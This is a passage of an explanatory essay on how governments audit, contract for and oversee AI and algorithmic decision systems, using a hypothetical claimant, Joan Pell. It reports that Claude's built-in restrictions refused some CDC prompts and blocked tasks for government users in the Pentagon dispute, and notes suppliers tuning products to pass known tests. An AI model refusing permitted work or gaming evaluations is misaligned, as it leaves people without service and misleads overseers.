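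*El empleo opaco de IA o algoritmos por los poderes públicos* (2026) argues that algorithms used by public bodies should meet the same standards of transparency as regulations, because both settle decisions in advance. This would prevent cases like Colorado's 900 rules, which were made without consultation. If courts also let people challenge an algorithm directly, as they often can with a regulation, one case could correct it for everyone. This would work better for written rules than for a language model, whose behaviour may change with a new version or a few different words in its instructions.

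Cases involving secret material need a different kind of representative. In some British national security cases, a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate examines evidence that the person concerned isn't allowed to see. A court could appoint someone similar when a company shows it a scoring method in confidence. But special advocates can't freely discuss the secret evidence with the person they represent. An advocate might not notice that the system recorded the wrong date for Joan's injury, when Joan would know at once that it happened in May, not March.

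Another option is a permanent public representative for the people a system affects, with the right to see error rates, draw a random sample of files, and bring a single case about a fault that affects many of them. A case costing €100,000 would be worth bringing for the 2,000 people who together lose €360,000 a year, but not for any one of them. The representative's budget should come from outside the agency, so that the agency can't cut it after losing a case. If correcting the fault raised payments for 2,000 people but lowered them for 200 others, the representative would face a conflict of interest, and the 200 would need someone else to argue for them.

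## Can auditors and legislatures check a system they cannot read?

The public representative suggested above would look for faults that no single claimant could prove. Auditors in many countries already do similar work, and they don't have to wait for a complaint. They can also measure how often a system goes wrong without understanding it, because output testing requires only a set of cases and the system's decisions about them.

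### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the system at Joan Pell's agency decided 200,000 claims last year. An auditor picks 3,000 of them at random, and staff compare each decision with the original letters. This takes 2,000 hours, at 40 minutes a file, and they find no errors.

There could still be errors among the other 197,000 decisions. If the true error rate is p, the chance that 3,000 random cases include no errors is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5 percent when:

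(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.001, or 0.1 percent

If about 200 or more of the 200,000 decisions were wrong, the auditor would very probably have found at least one error. Because the auditor found none, they can be 95 percent confident that the total is lower, which is a strong result to reach without inspecting the system.

The result is much weaker for small groups. If 2,000 of the claimants have spinal injuries like Joan's, only about 30 of them will be in the sample. Finding no errors among 30 cases rules out much less:

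(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.095, or 9.5 percent

Both results would still hold if the system had wronged up to 190 people with spinal injuries and hardly anyone else. The auditor can test for this by checking 300 claims from this group, which takes 200 hours. If those contain no errors either, the upper limit for the group drops to about 1 percent, or 20 people. But the auditor must first think to check spinal injuries, and complaints and appeals are probably the best source of such ideas.

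The calculation also assumes that staff recognise every error they see. If they recognise only half, the limit for all claims doubles to 0.2 percent, or 400 people.

Auditors should use both random samples and chosen test cases. Random samples are good for estimating how common errors are, but a well-chosen test case can expose a particular fault much faster. Testing Robodebt with an invented warehouse worker who earned A$26,000 in half a year would have revealed its mistake before the first letter went out.

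### Errors that nobody can confirm

Checking a decision requires a right answer to compare it with, which specialists call ground truth. There is a right answer about the date of Joan's injury, but whether she can still work is a judgement on which two good doctors may disagree.

An auditor can measure that disagreement. Suppose two doctors separately assess the same 500 files and disagree on 75 (15 percent). If the system's assessments also differ from each doctor's in about 15 percent of cases, there is no sign that it does worse than a doctor. If they differ in 25 percent, it probably does worse. This test misses any mistake that the doctors and the system share, such as giving too little weight to pain.

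The doctors should not see the system's answer first, because convincing advice easily sways people. *Legitimacy and Accountability in the Information-Era Administrative State* (Cohen, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) proposes that human experts redo a share of an agency's decisions without access to the AI or its recommendations. The experts would concentrate on the kinds of cases in which algorithms tend to make more errors, such as benefit claims from people with cognitive disabilities.

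Fraud models are harder to check because an agency usually learns the truth only about the people it investigates. If a model flags 1,000 of 10,000 applications and investigators find problems in 300 of them, the agency still doesn't know how many of the other 9,000 have problems. If investigators also look into 500 of those at random and find problems in 100, the model has probably missed about 1,800 problem applications (9,000 × 0.2). Choosing 1,000 applications at random would have turned up about 210, so the model found only about 90 more. The random check also means investigating 400 people with nothing wrong in their applications.

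### Amsterdam's test on real applicants

In 2025, journalists from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and *Trouw* reported that the bias in Smart Check, the welfare fraud model that Amsterdam abandoned, had moved from one group to another. The model used 15 facts about each applicant and left out nationality and gender, but it still wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch people. The developers then changed how much weight each past case had in training, which largely closed the gap on old data. In the live pilot, however, the model wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often.

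Removing nationality from the data did not remove the bias, and a correction that worked on past cases stopped working when new people applied. An auditor who tested the corrected model only on old files would have approved it. Testing only for fairness would also not have shown that the model was no better than caseworkers.

A council representing welfare recipients had opposed the project from early on. Its objection was partly about whether the city should treat applicants as suspects at all, which an error rate could not have settled.

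### What national auditors have looked at

The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), which checks the Dutch government's spending and performance, was early to examine individual algorithms. Its *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) reports that only three of the nine met all the basic requirements. Problems with the other six included poor control over how well the algorithm worked, and risks of bias, data leaks and unauthorised access. The full Dutch report, *Algoritmes getoetst*, emphasises that simple algorithms can affect people as much as complicated ones, which fits the history of Robodebt and MiDAS.

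Two years later, the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) counted 433 AI systems that the 70 organisations it surveyed used or had used. The organisations had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of these systems, and the auditors concluded that organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low risk.

In the United States, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, which had 126 active uses of AI in June 2025. The public list could leave out 65 of them because they were sensitive or exempt research. The internal list was also incomplete. It omitted tools for building criminal cases, and more than a quarter of its entries did not explain how the use would benefit the agency.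 The IRS began work in November 2022 on a tool for spotting possible insider threats among users of its systems, but did not list it until June 2025.

GAO also found that one IRS research unit had lost 63 employees who worked on AI full-time or part-time, and that the agency had no plan to replace their skills. The IRS agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations.

A separate GAO audit of the Small Business Administration (SBA) found that missing reports had made it harder for Congress and the public to oversee the agency's AI. MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* reports that the agency published none of the required lists of AI uses from 2021 through 2024. Its first list, published in March 2026, included seven uses, all in early development, so there may have been little to disclose in the earlier years.

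These audits found management and record-keeping problems that the agencies had not reported, but they did not measure how often an IRS model picks the wrong taxpayer. Inspectors at the VA came closer to testing outputs when they compared survivors' claims with the evidence on file. They found defects that a review of policies and inventories would probably have missed.

### The American rules and their first deadline

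US agencies also have to check their own systems. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually called M-25-21, sets minimum practices for high-impact uses. An agency has to test the system before using it and write an assessment of its likely effects. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. The agency then has to monitor the system, train the staff who use it and, where appropriate, offer people a human review and an appeal. If a use did not meet these requirements by 3 April 2026, the agency was supposed to stop it safely.

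Lacking an AI system's code doesn't excuse an agency from OMB's testing requirement. The agency can run test cases through the system and study the outputs, or give test data to the supplier and get the results back. The second option is risky because a supplier that has seen the test can adjust its product to pass. Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes* says other OMB guidance calls for independent evaluations to use data the supplier can't see. It also reports GAO's finding that agencies have struggled with early testing and continuous evaluation.

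M-25-21 has two larger gaps. Its definition of AI leaves out systems that only follow rules written by people, so it would not cover a new MiDAS built from logic trees. The memorandum also creates no rights for the public. If Joan's agency were American and skipped the tests, she could not sue it for violating the memorandum.

In the weeks after the deadline, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes mixed results. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that did not meet the requirements. The VA filled in all nine compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses in operation and took four others out of operation. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services had neither published updated lists nor responded.

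Some agencies reduced their obligations by reclassifying high-impact AI uses as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did this with both of its high-impact uses in operation. Both were versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, so the change may have been reasonable. The Environmental Protection Agency also reclassified a records system.

NASA's case is a small example of compliance on paper. A spokesperson said the agency's one high-impact AI use had the proper safeguards, but NASA's own list showed that the independent review was incomplete and the monitoring procedures were still in progress. An outsider could at least see the contradiction. When an agency fills in every field, as the VA did, nobody can tell from the form how good the tests were.

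The deadline made some agencies stop or reconsider particular uses, which voluntary principles might not have done. But the main evidence that an agency complied is its own statement, and the required reviewer works for the same agency.

### A dossier that a court can use

Caputo would give such records legal force. American courts review an agency's decision using its administrative record, the file of evidence, alternatives and reasons behind the decision. If the agency relied on an AI system to make a rule or decide a case, Caputo would make his proposed dossier on that system part of the record.

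Joan's agency would have to state whether its system advises or decides, and how often officials depart from its advice. It would describe the data, the error rates for different groups, and its attempts to make the system fail. It would also explain how it watches for drift, which is when a system gets worse because the world has changed. Caputo's example is a model trained on disability claims from before the pandemic, which may handle long COVID badly. The dossier would also list every change to the system, name the officials responsible, and identify anything a supplier refuses to reveal. A program that sorts the post would need far less documentation than one that recommends refusing benefits.

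He pairs this with a new approach for judges, which he calls deference to audit. They would defer to an agency only if it had kept the dossier, tested and monitored the system, and obtained independent verification that the system met set standards. Its expertise alone would no longer be enough. If the agency met these conditions, the court would presume that the technical side of the decision was reasonable. A challenger could still win by proving a specific flaw, such as a bias that the tests had missed.

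Under this approach, judges would check whether an agency followed a procedure, which they are good at. It also gives agencies a reason to pay for good tests. But it could make Joan's position worse. Her agency could show the court a clean sample of 3,000 claims, and the presumption would protect a system that might be wrong about nearly one in ten people with spinal injuries. She would need evidence about that group, and the agency might never have collected any. A court could avoid this by limiting the presumption to what the audit measured, so that thirty cases would not earn the agency any deference on spinal injuries.

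Caputo takes seriously the objection that his scheme only adds procedure. He replies that an agency can reuse one evaluation for many thousands of decisions, so he expects the cost of oversight to grow more slowly than the complexity of what government does. He accepts that if audit costs instead rise in step with the complexity of the models, his dossier will be one more layer of paperwork. Nobody has tried the scheme, so his prediction is untested. An inexpensive safeguard would be for an outside auditor to repeat a few randomly chosen tests from each dossier.

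### When an update changes the rule

An agency can audit a system thoroughly and then replace it. Caputo would look at whether an update changes outcomes, the factors behind them, the groups affected, or the model's basic design to decide if it is material enough to need a new legal procedure.

Imagine that Joan's agency replays 10,000 old claims through the current version of its system and a new one. Each version approves 6,200.

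| | New version approves | New version refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version approves** | 5,800 | 400 |
| **Old version refuses** | 400 | 3,400 |

The agency could truthfully report that its approval rate had stayed at 62 percent, even though 800 people would get a different answer. A trigger based only on the overall rate would miss this, so the agency should also count the people whose answers change.

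Some of the 800 differences may be due to chance. The agency can check by running the old version twice on the same claims. If the two runs differ on 50 claims, most of the 800 differences come from the update. If they differ on 700, the update may have changed little, but the agency has learned that it was deciding many claims partly at random.

Reviewers could then check 200 of the 800 claims without knowing which version made which decision. If the new version is right in 130 of them, it is probably an improvement. At that rate, though, about 280 of the 800 people would get a wrong answer where the old version had been right.

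The agency should also look at who received the 400 new refusals. People with spinal injuries make up 1 percent of claimants, so they should account for about four. If they account for 40, the update has in effect introduced an unannounced, stricter rule for spinal injuries.

For a material change, Caputo would have the agency revise the dossier, give public notice and explain the expected effects. If the update alters the standard the agency applies, he would treat it as an amendment to the rule and require the usual public consultation. The distinction is unclear, and agencies would have a reason to choose the lighter procedure. They could also split a large change into several small ones. To prevent this, agencies should compare each new version with the last one that went through the full procedure, not with the version immediately before it.

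M-25-21 requires agencies to plan a new assessment after a "significant modification", meaning one that makes earlier evaluations or documents misleading. The agency itself decides whether an update qualifies, and the memorandum doesn't require it to tell the people affected.

### A record of what was left out

Auditors who replay claims would see that a system's answers had changed, but might not see that the system had overlooked a document, such as the pharmacist's note about Joan's painkillers. Niu argues that auditors should be able to examine such omissions, and calls this a right to audit negative provenance.

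The system would save a bundle of records with each important output. The bundle would list the material that reached the model, the passages that the search retrieved but then dropped, and the passages that the software cut off because there was no room. Each omission would have a score and a standard reason code, such as "duplicate" or "too old". For a welfare or fraud system, the bundle would also record which databases and facts the software evaluated and then excluded or gave less weight. None of this requires access to the inner workings of a supplier's model.

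An official with 45 minutes won't read a long log of rejected passages. The log is more useful to an auditor who can search thousands of logs at once. If the software drops 60 percent of pharmacists' notes but only 5 percent of hospital letters, something is probably wrong with the search. The auditor could take 200 claims where the software dropped a note, put the note back, run each claim several times, and count how many decisions change.

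The log covers only what the search retrieved, so it would omit a letter that the search missed or that a clerk never scanned. The agency should therefore keep a simple list of everything in the file as well. Reason codes can also be wrong, because the same software that drops a passage assigns its code, such as "duplicate." Niu has proposed this design but not tested it, and storing the bundles would create another large collection of sensitive data about claimants.

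### Who can afford to find a fault

An auditor who depends on the agency may avoid embarrassing it. Caputo would combine audit units inside agencies with outside auditors such as GAO and the inspectors general, and add a central office to review the systems that affect the most people or carry the highest stakes. Niu would let evaluators block a system's release, and would judge their independence by the releases they had delayed or stopped. If evaluators have approved every system for five years, the systems may all have been good, but it is reasonable to ask for an example of one that failed.

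Outside auditors can lose their independence as well. Cohen and colleagues note that the Trump administration dismissed most of the inspectors general inside agencies. An official from OMB, which also directs agencies to adopt AI faster, has chaired the council that oversees inspectors general.

Cohen and colleagues propose a new independent body, the Office of Government Integrity, which would report to Congress, the White House and the public. It could inspect and test other agencies' systems, but could not change them or block their use. Because the office could itself become a means of surveillance, its investigators would have no direct access to citizens' personal data. This protection is sensible, but it would prevent the investigators from comparing Joan's refusal with her medical letters. Inspectors general or a court-approved team would still have to do that.

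Someone also has to correct the errors that auditors find. Cohen and colleagues propose that agencies review most appeals together instead of one at a time, and publish approval rates for different groups every month. After finding a fault, the agency would have to reprocess every affected case automatically, including those of people who never appealed. This would correct the cases of the 2,000 people who each lose €15 a month and have little reason to go to court. Cohen and colleagues say they were not much concerned with the cost of their proposals.

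### Auditors with AI of their own

AI could make checking much cheaper. Caputo suggests that one AI system could review every decision another makes, whereas people can check only a sample. He argues that most decisions would realistically go unreviewed if AI didn't review them.

Suppose 2 percent of the 200,000 claims at Joan's agency are wrong, which is 4,000 errors. A checking program reads every file, catches 60 percent of the errors and wrongly flags 3 percent of the correct decisions:

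4,000 × 0.60 = 2,400 errors found

196,000 × 0.03 = 5,880 false alarms

People then review all 8,280 flagged files, which takes 5,520 hours. If they had spent the same time on random files, they would have found about 166 errors. Even a mediocre program could therefore help a great deal.

The 1,600 errors it misses are more worrying because they may share a cause. If the checking program misreads the same kind of hospital letter as the system it checks, most of the missed errors could affect people with spinal injuries. The agency would see 2,400 corrections and might conclude that the problem was under control. People should therefore also check some of the files that the program did not flag, using the original documents. In this example, 600 such files would contain about five errors, enough to show that many remain.

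GAO has begun to use AI in its own work. GAO's *AI Strategy* (2026) requires a person to review any AI-generated content that informs an audit. The content must rest on sources that people can verify, and GAO must disclose that it used AI. The strategy also does not allow AI to replace site visits and first-hand evidence. These are good rules, but GAO says its efforts are still at an early or developing stage in all five areas it assessed. It has not yet created its framework for recording where AI-related data came from and how software changed it. GAO will need that framework fairly soon if it is to criticise agencies for poor records.

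### What a legislature would need

Legislators need to know what to ask for, but they don't need to read a model's weights. An agency could answer most of the important questions about a system on a single page. How many decisions did it make or influence last year? What was the error rate, how many cases did someone check, and who chose those cases? Which groups were too small in the sample to draw conclusions about? How many people would have received a different answer under last year's version?

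A committee could also have its auditor write, say, 500 test cases in secret, including some based on constituents' complaints, and order the agency to run them through the system. The agency would find it hard to pass this test with paperwork alone, and the test would work even if the supplier kept the code private.

Someone has to understand the answers, but Caputo describes members of Congress as short of time and their staff as spread too thin to match an agency's specialists. He suggests reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave Congress technical advice until 1995, or giving more of this work to existing support offices such as GAO. He also proposes an AI tool that would let staff ask questions about the record behind a new regulation. It might show that the benefits exceed the costs only if the agency values a life at a certain amount, and recalculate the result for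 other amounts.

Such a tool would need checking too. Niu cites a 2024 study of leading legal research products that search real documents before answering. They still gave made-up information in roughly 17 to 33 percent of tests. Newer products may well do better, but staff should open the cited page before a member repeats the answer in a hearing.

Audits can also be out of date by the time they are published. The IRS audit ran from April 2024 to March 2026, and its main figures were nine months old when it came out. A supplier could replace a model several times in that period. The Dutch court of audit, the Algemene Rekenkamer, has a faster routine and reports on the ministries every year. For 2025, it chose to examine algorithms at Customs and the police, and what happens when two of the government's shared IT providers have an outage. It sent its reports to parliament on 20 May 2026.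 The Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026) shows that the lower house's digital affairs committee had sent the auditors written questions about several of them by 9 June.

Questions have little effect if an agency can ignore them. The SBA did not publish its list of AI uses for four years, although US law required it to. Congress could make a system's funding depend on a recent error rate that an outside auditor has confirmed. The threat to withhold funding would be credible for a new tool, but much less so for a system that Joan's payments depend on. For that system, Congress could instead set aside part of the budget for testing and for staff who can process claims without the system. Caputo adds that none of this helps if legislators would rather blame an agency than supervise it.

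## What changes when a private company controls the system?

An agency can give an auditor or a court only the access that it has itself, and when a company runs the system, that access depends on a contract. Several companies may be involved. Suppose Joan Pell's agency uses a language model to summarise medical files. A developer trained the model, and a cloud host runs it. An integrator, a firm that joins other companies' products into one system, connected it to the agency's files and wrote its instructions. Contracts vary, but control often divides roughly like this:

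| Who | What they can usually see | What they can usually change or stop |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Prompts, if it also hosts the model or the contract allows it | Replace or withdraw a version, restrict uses, train the model to refuse requests |
| Cloud host | Technical logs, such as when the model ran | Suspend the account or retire the service |
| Integrator | Often the fullest logs, including the passages the model received | The instructions, the search and sometimes the choice of model |
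| Agency | Whatever the contracts provide | Stop using the system, or ask for changes |

The integrator's part of the system probably contains the log that would show whether the pharmacist's note about Joan's painkillers reached the model. An agency that negotiates access only with the developer may never get that log.

A tool that officials describe as their own can still depend on a supplier. The British government built Consult, which sorts responses to public consultations, but Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* reports that the tool runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. British officials call their partnerships with suppliers "collaborations" rather than procurement because they plan to develop the tools further, but OpenAI still decides how long GPT-4o remains available.

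Since March 2025, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's Claude models for national security work, through other companies' platforms. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not see the department's prompts and could not alter or shut down the model once it was deployed. The department and cloud providers tested each new model before approving it. Anthropic's terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, but the company had no technical means of enforcing those terms.

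Anthropic keeps more control over the ordinary commercial version of Claude, because its safeguards can detect activity the company considers harmful and sometimes intervene. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used that version, and it refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners arranged a fix. A benefits office that buys a commercial product may therefore have less control over it than a defence ministry has over a special version.

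### Trade secrets in court

Companies may also keep their methods secret from the people those methods affect. In *State v. Loomis*, the maker of COMPAS would not disclose how the tool weighted the facts behind Eric Loomis's risk score. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge a sentence based on a calculation he couldn't check. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected this argument in 2016, reasoning that he could check the answers and records used to produce the score, and that the score was only one of the things the judge considered. But the court required future sentencing reports to warn judges that the method was secret.

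Houston's school district used scores from a private company, SAS, as grounds for ending teachers' contracts. The scores estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. SAS withheld its equations and code from both the district and the teachers, and the district did not verify the scores. The teachers' expert had more access than any teacher would get and still couldn't reproduce them. The judge let the teachers' due process claim go ahead but didn't order SAS to reveal anything. He reasoned that if the secrecy made a fair process impossible, the district should stop using the scores to end contracts, and SAS could keep its secrets. In the settlement, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores that the teachers couldn't verify.

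The results differed partly because the Houston scores could get someone fired almost on their own, whereas the Wisconsin court thought Loomis would have received the same sentence anyway. The Houston teachers also had evidence that they couldn't verify their scores from their own records alone, since each score depended on data about many other pupils and teachers. The Houston ruling also only allowed a claim to continue, while the Wisconsin ruling decided an appeal.

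The Houston approach seems better for Joan. Checking the inputs would reveal that a program had recorded her injury in March instead of May, but not that the formula gave the date too much weight. Making the agency give up a score it can't defend also encourages it to ask for access before it signs a contract. In Spain's BOSCO case, the court could order disclosure of the code partly because the state had written the program, whereas a private supplier would have a stronger claim to secrecy.

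The contracts themselves can be hard to obtain. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that The Intercept, a news site, had to sue for records of the Pentagon's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

### How dependence builds up

A government's dependence on a company's AI can start with a low price. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole US government, announced that agencies could get ChatGPT for $1 each for a year, and Google's Gemini for 47 cents each through 2026. Specialised work costs more, and Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon that summer was worth up to $200 million over two years. In Britain, the Open Rights Group's *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated* puts the current total at about 1,500 public sector AI contracts worth £3.35 billion. The campaign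 group warns that departments could become locked into agreements with mostly large American companies.

*Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026) lists what an essential service may have to do to leave a supplier: rewrite its applications for a different interface, transfer large amounts of data, replace the services that check users' identities and monitor the system, redo any extra training of the model, and retrain staff. The move takes more work if the old system stored claims in a format that only its own software can read.

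Suppose this would cost Joan's agency €3 million, and a rival offers the same service for €1.2 million a year on a three-year contract. The current supplier can charge up to:

1.2 + (3 ÷ 3) = €2.2 million a year

Below that price, staying costs the agency less than switching, even at nearly twice the rival's price. A supplier can therefore benefit from charging a low price in the first year if the agency spends that year building its work around the product.

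Losing skilled staff makes it even harder for an agency to leave its supplier. Caputo points out that the US government is cutting its expert workforce just as it adopts AI faster. An agency that no longer employs the people who understood the old process may struggle to judge a competing product, let alone do the work without AI. Tran asks whether an agency still has an alternative that is technically, contractually and organisationally feasible. National AI statistics mostly don't measure whether agencies have such alternatives.

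Many agencies may also rely on the same model. Suppose ten agencies each have a 10 percent chance of a serious fault in any year. If their systems are independent, an average of one agency a year has a fault, and the others can lend it staff or check its decisions. If all ten use one model and the fault lies in the model, the average is the same, but all ten agencies fail together about one year in ten. A shared model does allow a fault that one agency discovers to be fixed for everyone, but the agencies have to tell each other about it, and each needs another way to work until it is fixed.

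### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

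The Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, replied that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. On 24 February 2026 he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth told military contractors to stop all business with the company, and the department then formally designated it a risk under two laws.

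The government mainly argued that a supplier must not be able to interfere with a lawful military operation. Under Secretary Emil Michael said that Anthropic had suggested the department call it in real time to ask for exceptions, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Anthropic said it had no objection to that use. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) supports the government's view that a company creates serious uncertainty if it supplies an essential system and reserves control over lawful uses.

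The courts have split on the designation. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled it unlawful under a law about the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, and added that the department was free to choose another supplier. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic had a back door into the deployed model, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had written to Amodei, "we are very close here", referring to their draft contract.

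A month later the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). It applied a 2018 law whose definition of supply chain risk covers sabotage or other manipulation by "any person". The majority emphasised that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once. Together with the argument over the military operation, this left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. The majority also held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation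 of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called Anthropic's model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, but that description fits every large language model. The concern about built-in refusals is more specific, and it is a fair reason to buy elsewhere, since a commander needs to know in advance which requests a system will refuse. It is harder to say whether that concern also justifies using a legal power designed for security threats. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that Congress's words point to a different kind of threat.

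The designation under the 2018 law still stands, but the dispute is unresolved. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argues that the ruling lets the Pentagon punish firms for refusing its demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In late November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree to rehear the case.

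The order to stop using Claude also tested how quickly the government could leave a supplier. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access immediately, and the VA suspended it on 3 March. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would disable Claude, and on 2 March told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". This information would have been more useful before the order. Military systems took much longer. A Pentagon memorandum of 5 March allowed 180 days, until 1 September, but *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved by 10 September. Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, and the Pentagon now uses several.

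The Pentagon showed that an agency can replace a deeply embedded model in about seven months if it has money, alternatives and orders from its leadership. A benefits office might take longer. The VA also lost access because of a dispute about weapons and surveillance that it had no part in. If Joan's agency had used Claude to read medical letters, the same order could have stopped her claim.

### Who should set the limits?

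A developer often knows its model's weaknesses better than a buyer does. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons mainly on grounds of reliability, and a company can reasonably refuse to sell a product for a job it thinks the product will do badly. A buyer that disagrees can run its own tests. He objected to surveillance partly on legal grounds, which are a weaker basis for a company to set policy. Voters can't remove a company's directors, and the company's limits last only until the government finds another supplier that accepts different terms.

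The executive branch knows what its operations require and answers to voters through an elected leader. But it would be setting limits on itself, and a promise to use a system only in lawful ways adds no protection beyond the law. Officials can also relax an internal policy without telling the public.

A legislature should decide what the government may do to people with these systems, because it can bind every agency and supplier at once and normally has to do so in public. Agencies can then write detailed operating rules, and companies can state before signing a contract which tasks their products do badly and which requests they will refuse. A fixed notice period would prevent a company from withdrawing in the middle of an operation.

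But legislatures are slow, and until they act, a supplier's refusal may be the only limit on a new use. That is a good reason to let companies decline a contract without being punished, even if they shouldn't have the final word.

### Keeping an alternative

Agencies can reduce a supplier's control in several ways, most of which cost money or staff time:

| Remedy | What it provides | Main cost or weakness |
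|---|---|---|
| Audit rights in the contract | Logs and unlimited test cases for the agency and its auditors | A higher price, and staff who can use the access |
| Notice of updates | Time to replay old claims before a change | Slower improvements, and two versions running at once |
| Fixed versions | The same model for tests and appeals | Old faults remain, and the supplier may charge to keep the version |
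| Open-weight model run in-house | The supplier can't withdraw or change the agency's copy | Computers, engineers and security |
| Publicly built model | Public control over training and documentation | The highest initial cost, and possibly weaker performance |
| Rehearsed work without the system | A tested way to continue when it fails | Delayed cases or extra staff |

Contract terms are the easiest place to start, and agencies have the most bargaining power before they sign. OMB's 2025 rules on buying AI already direct agencies to seek portable data, clear prices and notice of new AI features. Joan's agency would also benefit from terms that cover the integrator, guarantee 60 days' notice of a new version, and keep each old version available until all appeals against its decisions are over. Claude Gov shows that a supplier can provide a model that stays fixed until the customer approves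 a replacement.

Some developers publish a model's weights so that anyone can run it. The Open Rights Group recommends lower-cost open-source alternatives, but whether they save money depends on how much an agency uses them. If a supplier charges €3 for each of the 200,000 claims that Joan's agency handles a year, the agency pays €600,000. If the computers and engineers for an in-house model cost €1.5 million a year, each claim would cost €7.50. Five agencies of the same size might share a larger installation for €2 million a year, or €2 a claim, but any fault in the shared model could again affect all five.

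Public institutions can also build AI models. Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in 2025, with open weights and documentation of how they trained it. A public developer can let auditors examine the training data. But it may still rely on foreign chips and software, and a government that owns the model could be tempted to conceal its faults.

Neither approach makes a model understandable, because an agency that holds the weights has the same billions of numbers that the developer can't fully explain.

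None of these remedies keeps claims moving if the system stops. The ten officials at Joan's agency each decide about 80 claims a working day, or 800 in total. Without the software, they could fully check only 100 a day, so the backlog would grow by 700 a day and reach 14,000 after 20 working days. Keeping up by hand would take 80 officials, and the agency is unlikely to pay 70 more people just in case the system stops. But it could have one official work without the system for a day each month, which would delay about 70 claims. This would show whether staff can still find the original letters and judge a claim from them. The agency could also decide in advance whose claims come first. If 150 of each day's claims come from people with no other income, deciding those on time would take 15 officials, so the agency would need five more trained people it could call in from other work.

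## Which decisions should stay with human officials?

Joan Pell's agency can afford to keep some officials able to decide claims without software, but it still has to choose which decisions they should make. That choice depends largely on whether a decision applies a settled test, requires technical knowledge, or involves choosing between values.

### Three kinds of decision

Caputo divides agencies' work into three kinds. In mass adjudication, officials apply fairly settled criteria to large numbers of individual cases. In technical rulemaking, they combine scientific evidence, economics and policy into one rule for everybody. The third is choosing between values, for example when deciding how long patients should wait for a new drug while the regulator checks that it is safe. Science can inform such a choice but can't settle it. Caputo warns of "values laundering", in which a system appears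 to settle the matter by neutral calculation, which hides that somebody made a political choice.

He had earlier proposed criteria for handing work to AI. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, was concerned with the governance of AI itself, for example whether an AI could set the level of risk at which a company must test a new model. He took his criteria from the law on how Congress gives power to agencies, so they also suit ordinary government work:

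- The task has a specific, limited purpose, and the instructions are clear enough to judge the result against them.
- It isn't one of the matters that people have decided never to hand over without close human control, which might include the military use of autonomous AI.
- The system follows a set process and gives its true reasons, not plausible ones made up afterwards.
- People affected can take part, and the system has to address what they tell it.
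- The system is better at the task than the people who would otherwise do it.

Caputo calls this analysis preliminary. Officials may be tempted to take the last point for granted. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) says that too many American state leaders ask how they will use AI without first asking whether they should.

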